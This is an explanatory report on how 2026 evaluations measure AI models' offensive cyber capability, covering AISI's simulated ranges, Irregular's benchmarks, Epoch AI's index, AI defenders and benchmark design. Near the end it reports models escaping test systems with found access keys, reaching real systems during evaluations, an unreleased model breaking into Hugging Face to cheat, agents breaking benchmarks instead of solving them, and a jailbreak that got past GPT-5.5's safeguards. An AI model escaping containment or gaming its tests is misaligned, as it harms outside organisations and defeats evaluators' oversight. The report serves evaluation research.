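AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it can do both parts. This does not show that the model improved at the industrial part, because the first version might also have completed that part if it had got far enough.

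### No defenders and no penalty for alarms

AISI concludes from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has access to the network. Each of those conditions makes the test easier than many real intrusions.

Both ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network. Ghanem explains that attackers can gain initial access in many ways and that AISI wanted to know what an agent could do next. The score therefore leaves out initial access, where some attacks would fail.

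The networks also "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling", and the agent isn't penalized for triggering an alert. It can try one password after another or scan every machine, actions that would lead a watchful security team to cut it off. AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The two ranges do not measure an agent's ability to avoid detection, and this omission probably matters a good deal. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Ghanem had said a year earlier that an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check.

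The research organisation RAND also calls for tests with active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In RAND's experiments, one model saved time and money by using what a different model had already broken into. An evaluator can prevent this by resetting the range between attempts, but a company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion gives the next agent a head start.

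Real attackers have other advantages that the ranges leave out. They can choose the weakest of many companies, and a person can step in when the agent gets stuck. A 30% success rate against one undefended network is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any particular company, and could be too high or too low. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

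### Ranges with decoys, monitoring and simulated staff

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers two of the things missing from The Last Ones. Its eight company-like networks have 156 internal machines in total, and each is about the size of The Last Ones, with around 20 machines. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and it tests both whether agents can gain a foothold and what they do with it. Some networks contain honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder.

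In June 2026 the agents completed a fair share of these tasks but were not yet reliable from start to finish. They missed less obvious ways in, failed partway through long chains and gave different results when run again. They also set off the honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders, neither of which would have lowered their scores on The Last Ones.

CyScenarioBench, a private test by Irregular, imitates a working company more closely. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the designers study a real incident, work out what decisions the attacker faced and build a new network around those decisions. Monitoring tools react to the agent's actions, and simulated employees respond to attempts to deceive them, some more cautiously than others. The designers also map the possible routes and what each step requires, so they can tell whether a model chose a wrong route or lost track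 of what it had already done.

Irregular admits that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and people of a real company, and that its measures of how errors build up are still coarse. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check how realistic the monitoring is. *Introducing SOLVE+* describes Irregular's scoring system for whole scenarios and states that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, far longer than AISI's estimate for The Last Ones.

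Models scored lower on CyScenarioBench than on AISI's ranges. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 averaged 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. These scores fit Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

Scores have risen quickly since. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios and averaged about 66% on those nine, so most of its remaining room for improvement is in completing them more reliably. It could soon be hard to distinguish the best models using CyScenarioBench, because it has only ten scenarios.

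OpenAI also tests its models on internal cyber ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, and explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Success on a weakly defended range could not establish that a model has reached this level, and a model could complete The Last Ones every time and still fall well short of it.

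Results on Irregular's shorter tasks suggest that skill at attacking networks and skill at avoiding detection can develop separately. Astra succeeded in 100% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that test evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

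## Zero Energy: a simulated network with stronger defences

AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are weakly defended networks with a route that the designers planted for the agent to find. AISI built Zero Energy to test whether models could get through a network that someone had tried to secure. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

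### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps again helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

The builders planned the network much as a careful company would, by considering which attacks to expect, having experts review the design and following many standard defensive practices. The network has three separate parts (corporate, management and research), and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The machines also run endpoint protection, software that automatically looks for malicious activity.

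AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The designers of The Last Ones had built a solution into it, but nobody could be sure that Zero Energy had one until a model found it. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

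### 23 successes in 23 completed runs

AISI gave the agents the goal of taking control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That model's median run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much.

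Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Comparing the models with human attackers would require people to attempt the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so it did not need an unusually large budget. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its abilities than Astra's successes are about Astra's.

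The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. But earlier ranges may not have required it, since an agent that can reach the goal through a planted flaw has little reason to do original research. Some earlier models might therefore have been capable of it too.

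### Safeguards off

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results show the models' capabilities, but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

OpenAI has published a partial measure of the difference. In a set of tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An 8.5% failure rate is still high when an attacker can keep trying. But getting the model to attack a network is much harder than getting it to answer one request, because it would have to keep cooperating for many hours and OpenAI's monitoring would have to miss it.

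OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before launching GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9. Only approved security users can access a version that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI also monitors them.

### Nobody watching

Zero Energy has automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusions. This lack of a security team may be the most important difference from a well-run company. The median runs lasted 15 and 43 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice the intrusion and cut the agent off. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network.

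Zorz lists several smaller limits. AISI had switched off some built-in Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulated machines. The software baseline dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is hard to tell whether a larger network would be easier or harder to attack.

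### An unintended head start

A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI concluded that they had effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore not evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

The error matters less when comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones, where the agent also starts inside the network without any passwords. The error alone can't have made Zero Energy easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, apparently with the same head start.

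AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. We can write the chance of completing the whole attack as

P(success) = P(getting in) × P(reaching the goal once inside)

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs that start with a foothold in the network and 18% of runs that start outside it. If the foothold is typical of what the model gains by breaking in, the model breaks in about 20% of the time (18% divided by 90%), and the outer defences are the main obstacle.

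### Whether the result supports a "Critical" rating

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or devise and carry out new attack strategies "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

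Zero Energy is evidence about the second route because the agents received only a goal, and nobody had prepared a strategy for them to discover. It is less certain that the range counts as a hardened target, because protections were disabled, the agents had a head start and there was no security team. Still, the agents succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which is strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a reasonably well-configured network once they are inside and nobody responds.

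AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human operator could improve them. On the day of AISI's report, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

### What a jump from 0% to 100% does to a test

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had no successes on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, achieved a perfect score. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

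A pass-or-fail test is most informative about models that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. In the item response model that BRIDGE uses, the information that one attempt provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of success and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The information is greatest when P is 50%. At 95% it has fallen to about a fifth of that maximum, and it approaches zero as P approaches 0% or 100%.

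Zero Energy's results therefore show that both Astra models are better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how much. Sol may have failed one step from the goal or made no progress at all. The Astra models may have barely succeeded, or they may have been capable of succeeding on a much harder network.

Results on the range also don't show which of the two Astra models has the higher success rate. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so the runs could easily miss a difference of several percentage points.

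Partial credit would help, as it did on The Last Ones, but the steps there follow a route the designers laid out. Without a planned route, designers can't list the steps in advance, so making the range more realistic in this way also makes it harder to score. AISI could still record which parts of the network an agent had taken over, although agents on different routes might reach them in a different order.

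The models still differ in speed and cost. At the median, GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost 2.6 times as much. If AISI had stopped every run at 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved about half of them, and GPT-6 Astra would probably have solved far fewer. A stricter time limit can therefore make a saturated range useful again for comparing efficiency. Testing whether a model could handle a better-defended network would still require building one.

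AISI plans to test other laboratories' models on Zero Energy, and some may score between Sol and Astra. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, so results from the two ranges can't yet be placed on a common scale.

### Adding an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) propose a different response to saturation. They ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender, which could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

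The attacker first ran on undefended networks. It captured all five flags in a small commercial training lab in 77 minutes, and 52% of the 27 flags in a lab with 15 machines. On eight of MHBench's networks, with a limit of one hour per network, it captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. It also took full control of the professional exercises that the company CYBER RANGES runs for governments and armed forces.

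The researchers tried three ways of deploying the defence on MHBench. In the first, one defender sat on a single machine on an important path through the network. In the second, every machine had its own defender, and the defenders did not coordinate. In the third, one defender had full access to every machine and could apply the same protections everywhere at once.

With the most effective arrangement, the attacker's share of captured flags fell from 100% to 0% on two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. In a military intelligence exercise by CYBER RANGES, the number of captured machines fell from all 16 to none. In a business exercise, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. The attacker had captured 11 of 13 machines without opposition, which implies that it still captured about six.

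A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on MHBench. In the business exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out, and despite its early detection the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The comparison also involves commercial interests, because several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, and others work at CYBER RANGES.

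These results are good evidence that leaving out defenders can greatly inflate an attacker's score, but weaker evidence about how well a real company could defend itself. The main measures count flags and captured machines, so a defender could score well by shutting down services that employees need. Also, few companies would let an AI system change every machine at will.

### Whether AI defenders prevent saturation

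Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with an AI defender will stay difficult because better models improve both sides. That would be an advantage over Zero Energy, but only if the two sides stay fairly evenly matched. If the defender always wins, every attacker scores 0%, and the test can't distinguish between them, just as it can't when they all score 100%. This had already happened on three of the networks described above.

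An improving defender also makes scores harder to compare over time. If an attacker's score falls from 40% to 30% after an upgrade to the defender, the attacker may still have improved. Evaluators could keep one version of the defender fixed, but then the test can saturate again. They could also run many attackers against many defenders and calculate a relative rating for each, as chess federations do for players. These ratings show which side is likely to win, but not whether either is good enough for a real network.

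Equal access to models also doesn't guarantee equal use of them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He forecast that attacks would grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. At the time, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

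### Tests of defensive work

Security teams keep intruders out, but much of the rest of their job is working out from records what has happened. Other benchmarks test this without running an attack.

Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench gives an agent security logs from simulated attacks and asks it questions about them. To answer, the agent usually has to connect several records, for example by following a suspicious login to the machine and account behind it. Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests an earlier step, in which the agent reads published reports about attackers' methods and writes rules meant to detect those methods in a company's logs.

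The hard part of detection is avoiding false alarms. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. A rule that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real, and the staff may soon stop reading them. Questions about a known incident, like those in ExCyTIn-Bench, can't fully test whether an agent avoids false alarms, because the agent already knows that something happened. Rule-writing tasks like those in CTI-REALM come closer to testing this if the graders also run the rules on plenty of harmless activity.

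Defensive and offensive skill may also improve at different rates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite two other defensive benchmarks, CTIBench and CyberSOCEval, on which reasoning models improved less than they had in mathematics and coding. Those findings predate the Astra models, so they may no longer hold.

### FrontierCyber: real targets and uneven difficulty labels

Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware instead of a simulated network, and the agent must find unknown flaws that let it achieve a specific security objective. Axios reports that Irregular released a benchmark in late June, apparently FrontierCyber, whose objectives include gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network.

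In September 2026 Irregular published these success rates:

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels predict model performance poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Astra's largest gain was on Easy tasks, so an overall average would depend heavily on how many tasks the benchmark has at each level.

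Models still have more room to improve on FrontierCyber than on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run on AISI's hardest network but failed most of FrontierCyber's Medium and Hard tasks. However, a real product may not contain an unknown flaw that would let an agent meet the objective, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. The two zero scores on Elite tasks could mean that the tasks are very hard or that some of them are impossible.

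### Slater's objection

In July 2026 David Slater of Armadin told Axios that evaluators were testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He thought they were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He wanted them to test longer, more sophisticated attacks in settings that resemble working systems, and to measure how much effort and money the attacks take and how quickly a model gets past security controls.

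Zero Energy meets much of this demand. It requires a long attack on a network with real security products, and AISI reports the time and cost. It does not include a security team, whereas Dynamic Cyber Ranges includes an AI defender. FrontierCyber uses real targets, but its tasks involve finding flaws in products rather than moving through a company's network. None of these tests combines a realistic network, an active defence and previously unknown flaws.

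At least one group has tested agents on a real network instead of a simulated one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that searched for weaknesses on a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of the ten human participants. This is closer to the real environment Slater asks for, but searching for weaknesses with permission is different from attacking an organisation that is trying to stop it.

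Agents tested on live networks may also escape them. Slater himself described agents trying to escape his company's test systems using access keys they had found there. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet throughout. This makes the range less like a real company's network, but an agent that can breach a hardened network may also be able to escape a poorly isolated test.

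## Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5: why scores disagreed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, because it considered the model's cyber skills dangerous. Later that month, AISI reported that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tests. Some observers concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Then in May, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 exploited none under the same conditions.

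The scores disagreed mainly because evaluators had tested different versions of Mythos Preview and because several tests were too easy to separate the two models. Other research from 2026 shows that the number of runs, the budget and the safety filters can also change a score.

### A lead of three attempts

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below both, at 52.4% and 48.6%. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 of the 32 steps.

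AISI averages about five runs of each task. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 led by 75 successes to 72. Earlier in April, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73%, which would be 77 successes. That earlier score would have placed Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5.

Similar scores on so few tasks are weak evidence of equal ability. If we treat the 21 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Commentators still treated the result as a tie. On the same day, Willison (2026), who writes a widely read AI blog, summarised it as showing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but generally available. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution.

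### Putting different tests on one scale

In June, Epoch AI merged the scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploitation, and only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence.

Averaging the percentages would be misleading, because few models have taken every test and 50% on a hard test can be better than 80% on an easy one. Epoch AI instead applies the formula that BRIDGE uses for single tasks to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

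Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. This works because many models have taken more than one test, which lets the method "stitch" the tests together, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its capability is about 10 points above the first test's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second test is 20 points harder. If model B takes only the second test and scores 50%, it is 10 points more capable than model A, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on the first test.

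The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched its general index, it reported that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The benchmarks in the cyber index also count attempts differently. Most use pass@1, but SCONE-Bench uses pass@8 and OpenAI's internal cyber ranges use pass@16. A more lenient count makes a benchmark easier, but the method largely accounts for this because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from its scores. It would matter more if evaluators applied different rules to different models on the same benchmark. That may have happened on SCONE-Bench, where Mythos Preview's 100% comes from a remark that doesn't give the number of attempts.

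### Why the achievable maximum matters

The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. If faulty tasks limit the highest possible score on a test to 95%, the index understates how much the best models have improved.

Suppose a model scores 93% on such a test and the test's slope is 0.1. Without a correction, the formula places the model about 26 points above the test's difficulty. Dividing the score by the achievable maximum raises it to about 98%, and the formula then places the model about 38 points above the difficulty.

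Epoch AI therefore divides CyberGym scores by 0.95 and ExploitGym scores by 0.65. The ExploitGym maximum of 65% is a rough estimate, but Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results. This is plausible because every model scored far below the maximum. Changing the maximum multiplies all the scores by the same factor, and the method can account for most of that change by adjusting its estimate of the test's difficulty.

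### How far ahead of trend

Epoch AI compared each model with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025. A model is seven months ahead if the trend reaches its score seven months after its release.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is much less certain. The bottom of its interval equals GPT-5.5's central estimate. The overlap does not show that the two models are equal, because Epoch AI measures both against the same trend line, and an error in the line would affect both. An interval for the difference would be more useful, but Epoch AI does not give one.

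Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. Two of these results are less independent than the others, because Anthropic ran the model on ExploitGym and made the remark about SCONE-Bench. The index leaves out Mythos Preview's completion of Cooling Tower because AISI did not publish the average number of steps. Including it would probably have increased the lead.

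The index mostly measures exploitation, so we can infer little from the seven months about models' ability to find flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that ability and thought it unclear how much the ability had advanced.

Epoch AI has since expanded the cyber index, which now includes 34 cyber benchmarks alongside those in its general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes the cyber index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index can reveal a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether models are improving faster at cyber work than at other things. Developers can also optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, which would make those models look more capable than they are.

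### Two versions with one name

AISI ran its April tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. It later tested a stronger version, which completed The Last Ones twice as often. According to The Decoder, this stronger version was the one Anthropic had given to partners.

Epoch AI treats the two versions of Mythos Preview as separate models and places the early one very close to GPT-5.5. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were therefore roughly right about the early version, which AISI had tested, but wrong about the one partners were using.

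AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release, because later versions of the same model can also change AISI's estimates. Published scores should therefore include the exact version as well as the model's name.

### How an easy test hides a gap

Epoch AI's second explanation is that many of the tests first used to compare the models were nearly saturated. Saturation shrinks the gap between two models' scores even when the difference in their capability stays the same. Suppose one model is 5 points more capable than another, and they take a test with a slope of 0.1. By the formula, they score 50% and 62% if the test's difficulty matches the weaker model's capability, but 95% and 97% if the test is 30 points easier. A few faulty tasks could hide a gap of 2 percentage points.

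CyberGym is probably an example of saturation, with scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Saturation may also have made two OpenAI models look similar later. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had close scores on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, but Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in the harder FrontierCyber and Astra solved 86, according to Irregular. FrontierCyber also tests different skills, so saturation may not fully explain the difference.

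How steeply a benchmark's scores rise with model capability affects how long it stays useful. Epoch AI compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better, but only over a narrow range of capability, so improving models move past that range sooner.

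AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which is a better explanation than saturation for the tie on its expert tasks. Saturation can't explain the tie because both models scored around 70%, leaving plenty of room for higher scores.

### Changing one setting at a time

Published scores often come from tests that differ in several settings at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a gap. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission therefore ran a joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In its cyber part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two unnamed open models on Cybench and on InterCode-CTF's 79 easier tasks. They began with a standard setup that allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time.

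The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. In one set of runs, the two models averaged 68% and 57% on InterCode-CTF but only 11% and 8% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one model but not the other.

Doubling the token budget also made almost no difference, even though one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. That model often repeated plans that had already failed, so extra tokens led to more repetition.

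These results may not hold for stronger models. For example, AISI found large gains from bigger budgets on The Last Ones. Both models also solved so few Cybench tasks that a worse setting could not have lowered their scores much.

A stable success rate can also hide a large change in effort. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents usually found another way to do the same work, but token use on InterCode-CTF rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other.

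### How many runs are enough

The same model often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. On InterCode-CTF, this happened on 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) for one model and 45 (57%) for the other. With one attempt per task, many of the results would have depended on luck.

Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. To see why, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in half of the 79-task set and always gets the same result on the rest. The standard error from luck alone is about 4.0 percentage points with one attempt per task, 1.8 with five and 1.3 with ten. Going from five attempts to ten therefore doubles the number of runs but reduces the standard error by only about half a point.

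Some attempts failed because of flaws in the test. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or unavailable services in 13% of one model's failed attempts on InterCode-CTF and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Most of the affected tasks were still solvable, so a more capable model might have worked around the problems. Seah and colleagues suggest checking every task beforehand and considering whether to exclude those with repeated faults. Since the two models ran into these problems at such different rates, giving both the same faulty environment may not have been fair.

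### Success at a fixed price

Most cyber evaluations try to find the best a model can do with a generous budget. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, instead limited each attempt to a fixed cost. They ran 39 Cybench tasks three times each, for 117 attempts per model, and counted an attempt as a failure if it cost more than $2.10. These are some of the results from May to July 2026:

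| Model | Success rate | Refusals, out of 117 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | |

Cost per success is the cost of all 117 attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Kassianik and colleagues publish figures three times as high because they divide the same cost by the average number of tasks solved in one run. Both methods give the same ranking.

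Anthropic had declared Cybench saturated in February, yet Opus 4.8 scored only 76% here. The cost limit probably explains much of the shortfall. Kassianik and colleagues rescored the recorded attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. This lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 2.6 points but Opus 4.8's by 18.8, in a run from June. GPT-5.5's lead was therefore about 36 points at $0.80 and 20 at $2.10. A saturated test can still show which models are cheaper to use, but the size of the gap depends on the cost limit.

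Raising the spending limit helped less on Splunk's Boss of the SOC, a defensive test in which the agent searches a company's logs to answer questions about an attack. When DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The defensive test has been public for years, so Kassianik and colleagues also asked models the questions without giving them the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6%. Some answers may be easy to guess, but the large difference between models suggests that some had seen the answers in training.

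### Refusals that look like inability

GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.4% score is a very poor measure of its skill, because the model refused 106 of the 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Its low cost per success is also misleading, since a refusal costs almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused every task before using any tools.

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a customer who wants to know what a product will do, but not for estimating what the model could do with its safeguards off.

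OpenAI then verified the researchers' account, and Sol scored 87.2% in a new run. Kassianik and colleagues do not claim that verification caused the rise, because the date and possibly OpenAI's service had also changed. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two runs, so chance or some other change probably also affected the scores. Still, verification is the most likely explanation for most of Sol's rise, because refusals had caused all of its earlier failures.

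Safeguards also affect whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can be called equal. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 made no progress with OpenAI's usual filters on. But a low score with filters on can be falsely reassuring. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

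### When the agent can attack the test

A cyber benchmark measures how well an agent finds weaknesses in computer systems, but the benchmark is also a computer system that the agent can attack. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that breaking the benchmark can be easier than solving it. On some benchmarks, agents have reached near-perfect scores without solving the intended tasks. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat.

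Abdelnabi and colleagues describe cheating and competence in cybersecurity as uses of the same ability. A score gained by cheating is still misleading, because it doesn't show whether the agent could have done the assigned task. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. Most benchmarks instead rely on the model's training to keep it from cheating. That seems especially risky in cybersecurity tests, where evaluators often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

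Abdelnabi and colleagues' second criticism is that fixed tests become outdated. Developers repair the flaws, people publish explanations, and new kinds of flaws appear that the test does not include. Intrusion-detection researchers kept using datasets for over a decade even though the datasets became obsolete within two years. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that a model can score higher after training on the general format of security tests, even if it never sees the actual tasks. If so, a search for memorised answers would not detect the problem.

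The third criticism concerns variation between runs. Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to report the spread and the worst results as well as the average, because an agent that usually writes secure code may occasionally write something dangerous. An agent's own code can also cause grading errors. If an agent writes a faulty testing tool that crashes, a grader that checks only for a crash may credit the agent with finding a flaw. CyberGym's grading method reduces this risk.

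### Hidden markers, new tasks and the agent's record

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose hiding random markers, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a marker turns up in the agent's work, the evaluators know the agent reached something it shouldn't have, and they can discard the score. But an agent could use hidden information without repeating the marker, so the absence of a marker proves little.

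Evaluators could also test the benchmark first by telling an agent to cheat. If the agent fails with a budget of, say, $10,000, they might treat the benchmark as secure enough for tasks that cost less. This is only a rough guarantee, since a later model may manage to cheat for less.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest updating the tasks regularly so that tests don't become outdated, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index. One set of tasks would stay fixed to allow comparisons over time, and a second would change to reflect recent vulnerabilities and competitions. Agents could write some of the new tasks, but these might favour models with training similar to theirs.

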